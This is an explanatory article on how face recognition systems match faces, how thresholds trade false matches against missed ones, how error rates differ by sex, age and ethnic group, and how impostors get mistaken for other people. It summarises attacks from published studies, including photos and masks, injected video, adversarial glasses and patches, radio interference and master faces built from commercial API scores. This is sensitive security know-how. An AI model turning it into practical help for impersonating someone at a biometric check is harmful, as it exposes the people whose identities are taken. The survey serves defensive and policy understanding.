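# Attacks that make face recognition mistake one person for another

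## How a face recognition system decides who someone is

A face recognition system is software that compares images of faces and reports whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates to check travellers against their passports, employers to open doors, and police forces to look for suspects. The first attempts date from the 1960s, when a person had to mark points such as the pupils and the corners of the eyes on every photograph before a computer could compare the distances between them. Systems now use neural networks to compare faces.

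Face recognition systems do two jobs. In verification (1:1), a person claims an identity, say by handing over a passport, and the system compares the face with that one identity. In identification (1:N), the system searches for a face among many stored faces without a claimed identity. The stored faces are called the gallery, or the watchlist when police fill it with people they want to find. The new image is called the probe. Both jobs require enrolment, in which an image of the person, or numbers computed from one, is stored as the reference for later comparisons.

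Sometimes the system treats one person as a different, specific person, which is called identity replacement. This can happen by chance, through trickery at the camera or during enrolment, or through tampering with the model. Where it can happen depends on the steps between the camera and the system's answer.

### From the camera to a list of numbers

Suppose that Anna, an employee, walks up to an office door with a camera above it. The picture shows Anna, a stretch of corridor and half of a colleague. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on complete face recognition systems, explains that such a system usually processes the picture with three neural networks in sequence, with some simple geometry in between.

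The first network, the detector, draws a box around each face and marks a few landmarks on it, typically five: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then uses the landmarks to align the face, rotating and scaling it until the eyes sit at fixed positions. In the tests by Le Roux and colleagues, these were 30% and 70% of the way across the picture and a third of the way down. Alignment removes differences in pose and size that are unrelated to the person's identity, but a misplaced landmark leaves the face crooked for all the later steps.

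A second network, the antispoofer, then performs the liveness check. It scores whether the camera is facing a living person or a printed photo, a screen or a mask. If the check fails, the attempt ends. This step doesn't apply when police search from an archived photograph, because no one is in front of a camera.

If Anna passes, the third network, the feature extractor, turns the aligned face into an embedding, or face template. The input is a colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels, which is 37,632 numbers, and the output is a list of 512 numbers. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), one of the standard methods for training such networks, used these sizes and took 9 to 15 milliseconds per face, depending on the size of the network. The individual numbers in the list generally don't correspond to anything we could name, such as "length of nose". They are useful because two pictures of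 Anna give similar lists and a picture of somebody else gives a different one.

### Comparing two embeddings

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026) simplifies the rest of the system to two operations, enrolment and authentication. Enrolment computes an embedding and stores it. Authentication computes an embedding from a new image, measures its distance from the stored one, and returns "accept" or "reject".

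The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when one pictures them as arrows from a common origin:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow a. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Most modern systems scale every embedding to length 1, so the embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions and differ only in direction. The bottom of the fraction is then 1, so the score is a · b. The threshold is the score above which the system declares two faces to be the same person.

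A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Anna's enrolled photo is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1. Her image at the door, taken in poor light, is 40 degrees away at (0.77, 0.64). An image of Ben, a stranger who looks a little like her, is 50 degrees from her enrolled photo on the other side, at (0.64, −0.77). Anna's two images, the only pair from the same person, score 0.77 against each other. Ben's image scores 0.64 against Anna's enrolled photo and 0 against her image at the door, which is at right angles to his.

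The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between images of different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. NIST, the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, describes a false match as an "incorrect association of two subjects" and a false non-match as a "failed association of one subject".

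| Threshold | Anna's two images (0.77) | Ben and Anna's enrolled photo (0.64) | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | match | match (wrong) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.70 | match | no match | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.80 | no match (wrong) | no match | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

A threshold of 0.60 wrongly admits Ben, and one of 0.80 wrongly rejects Anna. A threshold of 0.70 gets both right, but only because it falls in the gap between their scores. If Anna turns her head and her image lands 55 degrees from the enrolled photo instead of 40, her score falls to 0.57, below Ben's, and every threshold that admits her also admits him. This violates the ideal that Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) describe in *SphereFace*, that the largest distance between two images of one person should be smaller than the smallest distance between images of two different people. They write that this is hard to achieve because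 one face varies a great deal and different faces can be very alike.

### Where operators set the threshold

With good photographs, a real system can separate matching from non-matching faces almost perfectly. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 police custody images. Images of the same person scored at least 3,981 against each other, and no search for someone missing from the gallery returned a candidate above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores produced no errors in more than 7,000 searches. The error count excluded comparisons between two volunteers who were identical twins, because their scores against each other fell in the range typical of a single person. The system never confused the twins in the test, but both had a photo in the gallery. If only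 one had been enrolled, a threshold between 3,051 and 3,981 would probably have matched the other twin to that photo.

Faces are harder to recognize in video from street cameras. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, nearly 4,000 passes, and again compared them with a watchlist of about 180,000 images. In a search, the counterpart of the FMR is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match above the threshold. The FPIR rises with the size of the gallery.

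| Threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | FPIR | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 |

Moving from 45 to 63 removed every false alert but also lost about eleven recognitions in a hundred. Even if the 4,000 passes had been independent, the zero in the last row would be compatible with a true false alert rate of about 1 in 1,300. They were not independent, because each volunteer walked by about ten times, so the true rate could be even higher. The contrast with the Idemia result does not show which algorithm is better, because one worked on photographs and the other on moving crowds.

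The scores have no common unit. A sensible threshold was around 3,500 for one of these products and 55 for the other. Many companies rent commercial online services that return a "confidence score", and Paik and Hwang note that the providers do not publish the formula. A threshold therefore means little until somebody has measured its error rates. NIST compares algorithms by their FNMR at a fixed FMR, which by default is one in a million for 1:1 tests. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported in March 2026 that an algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 had an FNMR of 0.0108 on border photographs at that setting, or about one wrongly rejected comparison in ninety.

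Choosing between the two errors is a contested policy decision. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the older software used by the UK's Police National Database. With no threshold, the right person came first in 99.9% of searches for people in the gallery. A threshold of 0.9 removed all false positives but reduced the share of correct hits to 91.9%. At 0.8, false positives returned, and their rates differed between groups. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias after a similar review in 2024, and police forces argued to have the order overturned.

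Some searches, which NIST (2021) calls "investigation", use no threshold. The software returns the most similar faces in the gallery, however poor the resemblance, and a person judges them. If the person being searched for is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong. When British police search with a photograph after an event, more than one officer typically looks through the candidates.

### People the model never saw in training

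The firm that trained the feature extractor probably never had a picture of Anna and did not need one. Recognising people who were not in the training data is called open-set recognition, and almost every system in practical use depends on it. In closed-set recognition, everyone the system will have to recognise is already in the training data. Liu and colleagues point out that closed-set recognition is ordinary classification, whereas open-set recognition requires a space in which people can be told apart by distance. The system then identifies someone by comparing the probe with each identity in the gallery, which amounts to a series of verifications.

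The network learns this space by being trained to classify labelled pictures by person. One of the sets that Deng and colleagues trained on had 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. During training, the network has an extra final layer that holds one direction on the sphere for each person, which acts as a centre for that person's images. Each time the network processes a picture, the training procedure adjusts the network so that the picture's embedding turns towards the right person's centre and away from all the others. The angle between a picture and its own centre is around 90 degrees at the start, which means the two are unrelated, and around 30 degrees by the end.

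ArcFace adds a handicap. For each picture, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_own + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_own + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_other) ) ]

θ_own is the angle to the right person's centre, the θ_other are the angles to everybody else's, and s is a fixed scale, 64 in the experiments. The handicap is m, set at 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees. A picture 40 degrees from its own centre counts as if it were 69 degrees away, so its cosine drops from 0.77 to 0.36 and training keeps pulling it in long after an ordinary classifier would have been satisfied. The result is tight clusters with empty space between them.

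Then the developers remove the final layer, which contains the 85,000 training identities. The remaining network can turn any face into a direction, including faces from outside the training set, because it had to learn what makes people differ in general. Enrolling Anna therefore takes one picture and no further training. In 2018, a network that Deng and colleagues trained on only about 10,000 people reached 99.5% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether two photos show the same person, and 95.2% on a test of faces at different ages. The researchers had removed anyone who appeared in both the training and the test data.

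A classifier with a fixed list of names keeps its final layer, which has one output per name. The classifier picks the name with the highest output and needs retraining whenever someone is added. Researchers like this design because it is easy to build and attack. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) observe in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* that most published attacks on face recognition work only against classifiers of this type. Le Roux and colleagues make the same complaint about research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only for inputs the attacker chose.

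This difference matters for judging risk. Against a classifier, the attacker only has to push an input into the region labelled with the victim's name. One crude attack raises that name's score for every input, but it is easy to notice because it also misidentifies innocent people. An open-set system has no separate output for each name, so the attacker has to move the embedding close to that of a reference image. That image may not exist yet, since the victim might enrol months after the tampering. A 99% success rate against a classifier with a few dozen names is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a passport gate. The gate may still be vulnerable, because some attacks do carry over to open-set systems.

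### Identity replacement and its neighbours

Zehavi and colleagues describe two opposite ways to attack the space of embeddings. An attacker can merge two people, so that images of the first match images of the second, which is identity replacement. An attacker can also shatter one person, so that two images of that person no longer match each other. This is a form of evasion, in which the system fails to recognise someone, and a person on a watchlist might want that.

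Replacement is a false match, and it usually harms a real person, whose name ends up on a door log or in a police file. Evasion is a false non-match, which attaches nobody's name to the face. A higher threshold makes replacement harder and evasion easier, so an operator cannot defend against both with the same setting. In the definition, "specific" means that the system gives the face a real person's identity, even if nobody chose that person beforehand.

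Replacement can happen in three ways. In an accidental false match, the system works as intended, but two faces are too similar for it to tell apart. Paik and Hwang use the standard term "zero-effort impostor" for someone who tries to pass as another person using their own face. The chance of success on one attempt is the FMR, provided that the test data resemble the people who actually use the system. With a deceived input, the model is sound, but someone gives it a misleading image, either at the camera or at enrolment. With an altered model, the fault lies in how the network turns a face into numbers, and the face in front of the camera can be genuine. A published FMR covers only accidental false matches. Each kind also needs different defences. A liveness check may stop a printed photo, but it does nothing against a model that someone has altered to treat two living people as the same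 person, and retraining the model does not correct a wrong photo in the gallery. Some attacks combine the last two kinds, for example when an accomplice enrols wearing an object that a tampered model has learned to respond to.

An identity can change hands at six points:

- At the camera, someone presents a photo, a mask or a specially designed pattern that makes the probe resemble another person.
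- At enrolment, someone gets a false or manipulated image accepted as the reference, and later comparisons then match the wrong face.
- In the gallery, someone with access to the database swaps or relabels stored faces, so that a correct comparison leads to the wrong name.
- In the training data, someone plants altered or mislabelled images from which the detector, the antispoofer or the feature extractor learns a backdoor.
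- In the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, someone edits the values directly and passes the file on as an ordinary fine-tuned version, meaning one with some further training on new data.
- At the screen, a guard or police officer takes a candidate that the software merely proposed for an established identity.

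## False matches that nobody caused

A system can mistake one person for another even when the model is sound, the gallery is correct and everyone in front of the camera is honest. Paik and colleagues describe the rate of this error as the usual baseline for attacks, meaning that an impersonation method has to succeed more often than a stranger who shows their own face. The baseline is the false match rate (FMR) for a single comparison, and in a search it also depends on the size of the gallery.

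### How the error grows with the gallery

Suppose that Ben, who has no photo in the gallery, walks past a camera and the system compares him with N stored faces. Each comparison produces a false match with probability FMR, and correctly finds no match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N of them come out right is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match is whatever remains:

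P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If the false match rate (FMR) is one in a million and the gallery contains one million people, a search has about a 63% chance of producing at least one false match. The average is one false match per search, but about 37% of searches produce none, 37% produce one and 26% produce two or more.

| Faces in the gallery | Chance of a false match at an FMR of one in a million | FMR needed to keep the chance at one in a thousand |
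|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | one in a million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | one in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | one in a billion |
| 12,000,000 | more than 99.99% | one in 12 billion |

A threshold that works well at a passport gate would therefore bury a national database search in false matches.

When the chance of a false match in a search is small, it is roughly N × FMR, the gallery size times the false match rate, so a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many false matches. The National Physical Laboratory used this approximation when it tested Corsight's live recognition software, scaling down its results because its test watchlist was far larger than police would normally load. At a threshold of 55, it calculated one false alert per 5,700 passes for a watchlist of 18,000 and one per 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. Both calculations are based on seven false alerts.

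Only three of the 401 volunteers triggered those seven alerts, which points to the weakness of the formula. It assumes that every comparison is independent and has the same odds of a false match. In reality, some people closely resemble someone in the gallery and may trigger an alert each time they pass, while most people never do. When false matches cluster like this, fewer searches produce one than the formula predicts from the average FMR, but the same few people are falsely matched repeatedly. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also warns that the formula does not apply to some search algorithms, because they do more than run N separate comparisons and sort the results.

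A search with no threshold always returns someone, because it lists the most similar faces even when the right person isn't in the gallery. A very low threshold has the same effect. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Idemia algorithm, every search for someone who wasn't in the gallery returned a wrong match at a threshold of 1,000. A larger gallery makes the mistake harder to spot, because the closest wrong face will look more like the probe.

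### NIST's current results

Companies submit their algorithms to NIST's ongoing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary by Neurotechnology, one of the competing companies, gives the results as of 19 October 2026, when NIST listed 451 developers with one algorithm each.

| Images compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
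| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles differing by 45° or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and self-service kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Because NIST fixes the FMR, difficult images can only show up in this table as missed matches. In use, they can also lead to false matches. A kiosk with the median algorithm would turn away 13 of every 100 honest travellers at this setting, which gives its operator a strong reason to lower the threshold, which would allow more false matches. Kiosk photos are difficult because no one supervises how they are taken. Many show the face from above, some cut part of it off, and some have other people in the background.

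Ageing is no longer much of a problem for the best algorithm, which did no worse on mugshots taken 12 or more years apart, although the median algorithm did worse. NIST (2019) had attributed most of the remaining search errors to long-term ageing, facial injury and poor images. For at least 5% of images then, the right person often came first, but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

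For 1:N searches, ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people who were in the gallery. This was at an FPIR of 0.001, meaning that the algorithm wrongly named somebody in one of every thousand searches for people who were not in the gallery. The leaders have improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million identities, and had cut its errors in visa and border searches by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry.

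### Twins and lookalikes

Better cameras would prevent many missed matches but far fewer false ones. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similar facial anatomy, which would still be visible in a perfect photograph. Reflections and glasses can also cause false matches, but only with particular algorithms.

Identical twins are the extreme case. The photos of the pair in the National Physical Laboratory's Idemia test scored like photos of a single person, and they did with the older police software as well. An FMR of one in a million doesn't measure such a pair's risk, because it is an average over all pairs and their risk is among the highest. NIST studies twins separately, and its 2022 report used photos from Twins Days, a festival for twins, as well as immigration-related images.

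Two unrelated people rarely look alike enough to be mistaken for each other, but searching a gallery of a million faces means a million comparisons, any of which could produce a false match. False matches are also more likely between similar people. NIST's general 1:1 tests exclude comparisons between a man and a woman, who would be too easy to tell apart, and its demographic tests compare only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. An employer whose staff are mostly young women from one region will probably have a higher false match rate than the average across all kinds of people.

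### Differences by sex, age and ethnic group

In 2019 NIST published a study of how error rates differ between groups. According to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*, NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.3 million images of 8.5 million people, taken from police bookings, visa files, border crossings and applications for immigration benefits. NIST concluded that most of the algorithms performed differently for different groups. Privacy SOS, a campaign site, says the researchers set each algorithm's threshold to give a fixed FMR for white men, such as one in 10,000, and compared other groups with that rate. By its interpretation, most algorithms did worse on the faces of Black, Asian and Native American people, women and the elderly.

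NIST now publishes such figures for every 1:1 algorithm, in a table last updated in March 2025. It sets the threshold so that the overall FMR on high-quality portraits is 3 in 100,000. It measures the FMR separately for 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and lists the best group, the worst group and the ratio between them. According to NIST, the gaps arise because in some groups two strangers get higher similarity scores on average, so the same threshold produces more false matches. One possible cause is that the training data contained too few faces from those groups.

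The National Physical Laboratory found a large shift of this kind in the Cognitec software that British police use to search their national database. The results became public in December 2025. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photos were not in the gallery. The gallery held roughly 30,000 custody images for each combination of sex and the three ethnic groups. At a threshold of 0.90, no search returned a wrong person. These are the shares that did at lower thresholds:

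| Threshold | All | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

Age mattered too. At 0.80 the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

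Liberty Investigates reported that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The gap is real, but the factor of 100 is uncertain because it comes from dividing by a rate of 0.1%, with a margin of error about as large as the rate itself. The volunteers also included only 60 Black women, each of whom supplied several images. A single figure for an ethnic group can also obscure the difference between men and women. In the table, the 5.5% rate for Black people overall at 0.80 came almost entirely from women.

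Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but created a different inequality. The software then found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones.

A false match in this kind of search harms someone in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the probe image. The two usually belong to the same group. The laboratory therefore calculated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the probes followed the pattern of police arrests. With no threshold, white men made up 47% of these candidates and Black women 4%. With a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 29% and 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the bias of the algorithm. A threshold made the shares more unequal, but it reduced the number of false candidates in every group, so the people in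 the gallery were still better off with one.

### The dispute over the best algorithms

Industry groups have argued since the 2019 study that these differences hardly matter in good products. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, pointed to false match rates of under 1% despite the size of the differences, and cited a think tank essay titled *The Critics Were Wrong*. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the association adds that NIST tests every algorithm it receives, including early prototypes that companies are unlikely to sell.

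The two sides disagree partly because critics compare groups with each other, while the industry looks at how low the rates are in absolute terms. If an algorithm has an FMR of one in 10 million for one group and one in 100,000 for another, both rates are tiny at a passport gate, and the hundredfold difference has little practical effect. In a search of 100,000 faces, however, the formula gives a 1% chance of a false match for the first group and 63% for the second. A rate of "under 1%" is not reassuring in a search, because an FMR of 1% makes a false match practically certain in a gallery of only a thousand people.

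The best evidence for the industry's view comes from the Idemia algorithm, which the UK government has bought to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory tested both on the same images. Over a range of thresholds, Idemia made no errors, so the laboratory had no differences between groups to measure. When it lowered the threshold until 2.0% of searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false match, the rates were 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. That gap was much smaller than Cognitec's at a similar overall rate, and too small to be statistically significant in a test of this size. At an overall rate of 5%, false match rates differed significantly only by age.

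One reason not to treat the matter as closed is that operators do not always use the best algorithm. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the police version of Cognitec's software dates from 2020 and that the company has updated the software several times since. According to its own *Summary* (2025), the Home Office was still using the 2020 version in December 2025 for about 25,000 searches a month.

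Racial differences in false positives tend to return when operators lower the threshold, which they have reasons to do. Computer Weekly reports that in an earlier National Physical Laboratory test of NEC's NeoFace, false positives rose at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 and affected more Black people than Asian or white people. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, Tony Mansfield, one of the laboratory's scientists, told MPs that he did not believe the police used such low settings. But the police did choose a lower threshold for the national database. Liberty Investigates found that a higher threshold ordered in 2024 had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%, and that police chiefs reversed the change a month later. That drop includes both good leads lost and false candidates avoided, so it doesn't show whether the forces'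 complaint was justified.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold, but the official summary gives enough information to estimate it. According to the Home Office, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, if that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's test, it found the right person in 97.4% of searches at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. The police setting is therefore probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The Home Office describes these differences as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" and relies on the trained operator and the investigating officer to check each candidate. The laboratory tested only the software, so it did not measure how many errors those two people catch.

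### From the benchmark to real use

The photographs in the British tests were much better than what detectives usually have, which are images from CCTV, dashcams, doorbells, phones and social media. The volunteers' faces were fully visible and in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers generally retook blurred shots. Neurotechnology notes that the eyes in NIST's border photos are only 38 pixels apart on average. The National Physical Laboratory cautions that image quality affects the scores of both matching and non-matching faces, and that operators may have to adjust the threshold. The clean gap between Idemia's matching and non-matching scores could therefore shrink or vanish on CCTV stills.

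The tests were also easier in less obvious ways. The laboratory used images of the volunteers collected in 2022 as both probes and references, so the faces had hardly aged between the two. In the Cognitec test, staff intervened on 28 probes with odd results, for instance because the software had not found the eyes or had picked up a small face in the background. They could mark the eyes by hand and run the search again. Police can do this with the software too, but there is no time for it when a camera is monitoring a crowd.

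Location also matters. In the National Physical Laboratory's street test at a threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognised 93% of the watchlisted volunteers in video from one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84% in video from another day at Oxford Street. This gap was slightly wider than the one between demographic groups. All filming took place on sunny days, so the test did not cover rain or darkness.

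False matches also become more likely as the gallery grows. The police database contains about 19 million images, over 100 times as many as the test gallery. Applying the formula to Cognitec's 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 raises the chance of a false match in a search for an absent person to about 94%. That is almost certainly too high, because only 56% of real police searches returned any potential match, right or wrong, before the threshold went up in 2024. The difference is probably due in part to errors being concentrated on a few people and to the database having a less balanced mix of people than the test gallery. Poor photographs may also score low against everyone, which would hide some false matches along with some true ones.

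## Impersonation that leaves the model untouched

Without altering the model, an impostor can succeed far more often than expected from the false match rate (FMR). The impostor can change the probe to resemble a stored face, or get a misleading reference into the gallery and match it later.

### Photos, replays and masks

In a presentation attack, the impostor puts an imitation of the victim's face in front of the camera, such as a printed photo, a video on a screen or a mask. The impostor needs a likeness of the victim to do this, and Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) point out in *Biometric Backdoors* that social media are a plentiful source.

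The feature extractor offers little protection, because it is trained to ignore differences in lighting and image quality. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, note that many current models accept faces filmed from a computer screen if no separate liveness detector checks them first. They relied on this in their laboratory, showing pictures of 50 people on a laptop and filming the screen with a phone. With three of the seven models they tested, every frame of a person matched every other frame of that person at an FMR of 0.1%. They compared screen recordings only with each other, so this result does not measure how often a recording would match a photo of the living person.

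Protection depends on the liveness check. This check may test for the texture of paper, the glare of a screen, a lack of depth, or an infrared image that does not look like skin. Some systems require the person to blink or turn their head, which stops a still photo but not necessarily a mask.

Part 3 of ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard for detecting presentation attacks, covers testing and uses two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector mistakes for living faces. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of honest attempts that it mistakes for attacks. Testers report the APCER separately for each type of imitation, because a detector that catches every printed photo may still miss a silicone mask.

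Suppose a detector misses 1% of printed photos and the matcher accepts 95% of those. An impostor with a photo then succeeds about once in 105 attempts, even if the FMR is one in a million. Making the matcher stricter would hardly help, because a good photo of the victim scores almost as high as the victim.

### Video in place of the camera feed

An injection attack bypasses the camera. The attacker feeds a file into the software as if the camera had just recorded it. The file can be a synthetic video of the victim that moves and blinks on request. The attacker must control the device or the connection between the camera and the matcher. Attackers rarely have this control at a passport gate, but they do when they enrol remotely with their own phone.

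A detector that looks for paper and screens may miss an injected video, which involves neither, so the system also has to establish where the images came from. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance on manipulated document photos, recommend equipment that sends pictures straight to the agency and uses cryptography to prevent tampering or uploads. A passport photobooth can work this way, but it still needs a liveness check because someone could hold a tablet up to its camera. Another option is a secure phone app that detects both injected video and images held up to the camera. Ngan and Grother trust all these methods less than a photo taken under supervision, and they give no error rates for them.

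Lovisotto and colleagues exclude attackers with digital access to the sensor, because they could control the input perfectly and would need no cleverer method. Yet many studies test other attacks by editing image files. The resulting success rates apply most directly to someone who can inject images, and will often overstate how often an attack would work for someone who has to stand in front of a camera.

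### Glasses, stickers and patterned face masks

An adversarial accessory is an ordinary object, such as a pair of glasses, with a printed pattern that misleads the model. The pattern is calculated to move the wearer's embedding closer to the victim's. The wearer does not have to look like the victim to a human.

The calculation is much easier in a white-box attack, where the attacker has a copy of the model. In a black-box attack, they don't, so they usually design the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this difference matters. It tested glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and face masks with a coloured grid, all added digitally to photographs.

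On classifiers with a fixed list of 100 people, the results for impersonating a chosen person were as follows. The ranges cover five models.

| Accessory | Attacker has the model and its training data | Attacker has neither |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 58–99% | 0–2% |
| Stickers | 50–100% | 0–1% |
| Face mask | 60–100% | 0–1% |

Tong and colleagues tested open-set systems on 100 pairs of different people, at a threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a thousand. When the attacker had no access to the target model, the success rate for impersonation with accessories was below 10% in most cases. Evasion was far easier under the same condition, and the glasses stopped one open-set system from recognising their wearer in 79% of cases and another in 54%. An evader can move in any direction away from their own stored face, while an impostor has to end up close to one particular face.

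Later success rates are higher but less consistent. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, designed a patch to make any wearer match one enrolled person. It worked in 82% to 97% of cases on the model used to design it, depending on the set of photographs, and in 0.2% to 85% of cases on five other models. Part of the increase since 2021 may come from the threshold, because Chen and colleagues used the same similarity score for all models, and at that score up to about 1.5% of ordinary faces matched without any attack. In this test they also added the patch by editing image files. The study shows that patterns sometimes carry over between open-set models, but it does not show how often they would work at a passport gate.

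This attack is hard for a liveness detector to catch because the person wearing the accessory is alive. The detector may still detect the flat printed area, and a separate detector can search for patches. The simplest defence is to ask people to remove anything that covers part of the face, which is practical at a staffed desk but much harder with a street camera.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka disturbed the camera electronically instead. They held a copper loop next to an unmodified phone and used radio-frequency interference to put faint vertical stripes on its pictures. This mainly caused the systems to reject genuine users, not to accept impostors. At a false match rate of 0.1%, one model went from rejecting fewer than 1% of genuine matches to rejecting all of them, and a commercial product went from 0% to 22%. Two large models trained with the ArcFace method showed no effect.

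Three models also matched some disturbed faces to other people, though the attacker could not choose whom. At an FMR of 5%, they did this for 88% to 96% of the faces. By the gallery formula, any face has about a 92% chance of matching at least one of 49 strangers at that setting, so once the stripes had stopped a face from matching its own identity, it was almost certain to match someone else. At an FMR of 0.1%, only one of the three models made such errors, for 14% of the faces.

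### Master faces

All the attacks described so far target a particular person. A master face is an artificial face designed to match as many people as possible, so the attacker does not have to know who is enrolled.

The idea rests on the uneven distribution of embeddings. Picture each person as a point on the sphere, and each face the attacker tries as the centre of a round cap that contains everyone who would match it. If the points were spread evenly, every cap would contain about the same number of people and no face would be better than another. In reality, some regions are crowded. An attacker with Q attempts therefore wants Q caps that together contain as many people as possible:

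success rate = P(the victim lies in at least one of the Q caps)

Overlap between the caps wastes attempts, so the best set isn't necessarily the Q most crowded spots. Random faces give a baseline of roughly Q × FMR.

The first papers on master faces attracted much attention because the faces appeared to beat this baseline. According to Paik and colleagues, several follow-up studies then found that the faces worked only on outdated systems. On modern systems, the early master faces did no better than a stranger's own face. A master face depends heavily on the model used to make it, because another model arranges people differently and its crowded regions are elsewhere.

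Paik and colleagues revived the attack in 2026 by using similarity scores from commercial face recognition services. Companies that rent one of these services, such as Amazon Rekognition, often disclose which one they use. An attacker can buy access to the same service and request scores for faces they choose. From those scores, the attacker can learn enough about how the service arranges faces to find good caps, without access to the target company's system or to any enrolled person. This cost about $100 for Amazon's service.

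These are results for one set of photographs, where "random faces" means trying ordinary pictures of strangers:

| System and FMR | Attempts | Random faces | Master faces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source model, 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% | 8.2 |
| Open-source model, 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.5 |
| Open-source model, 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.050% | 0.211% | 4.2 |
| Amazon, 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.9 |
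| Amazon, 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 6.6 |
| Amazon, 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.041% | 0.114% | 2.8 |

The headline ratio of 9.5 is the least certain of those for the open-source model. The smallest rates reported for these photographs suggest there were slightly under 8,000 of them, so 0.076% is only about six faces. On a second set of 10,572 people, the ratio at the same setting was 4.0. The eightfold gain at an FMR of one in 10,000 is more reliable because it appeared in both sets and involved several times as many matches.

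Even with a large ratio, the attack usually fails against a single enrolled person. It is more likely to succeed against a gallery, because the attacker needs to match only one of its members. With ten attempts against Amazon's service at an FMR of one in 100,000, master faces matched 0.051% of the people in the second set, compared with 0.015% for random faces. In an office with 1,000 enrolled employees, using master faces instead of random ones would raise the chance of getting in as somebody from about 14% to 40%.

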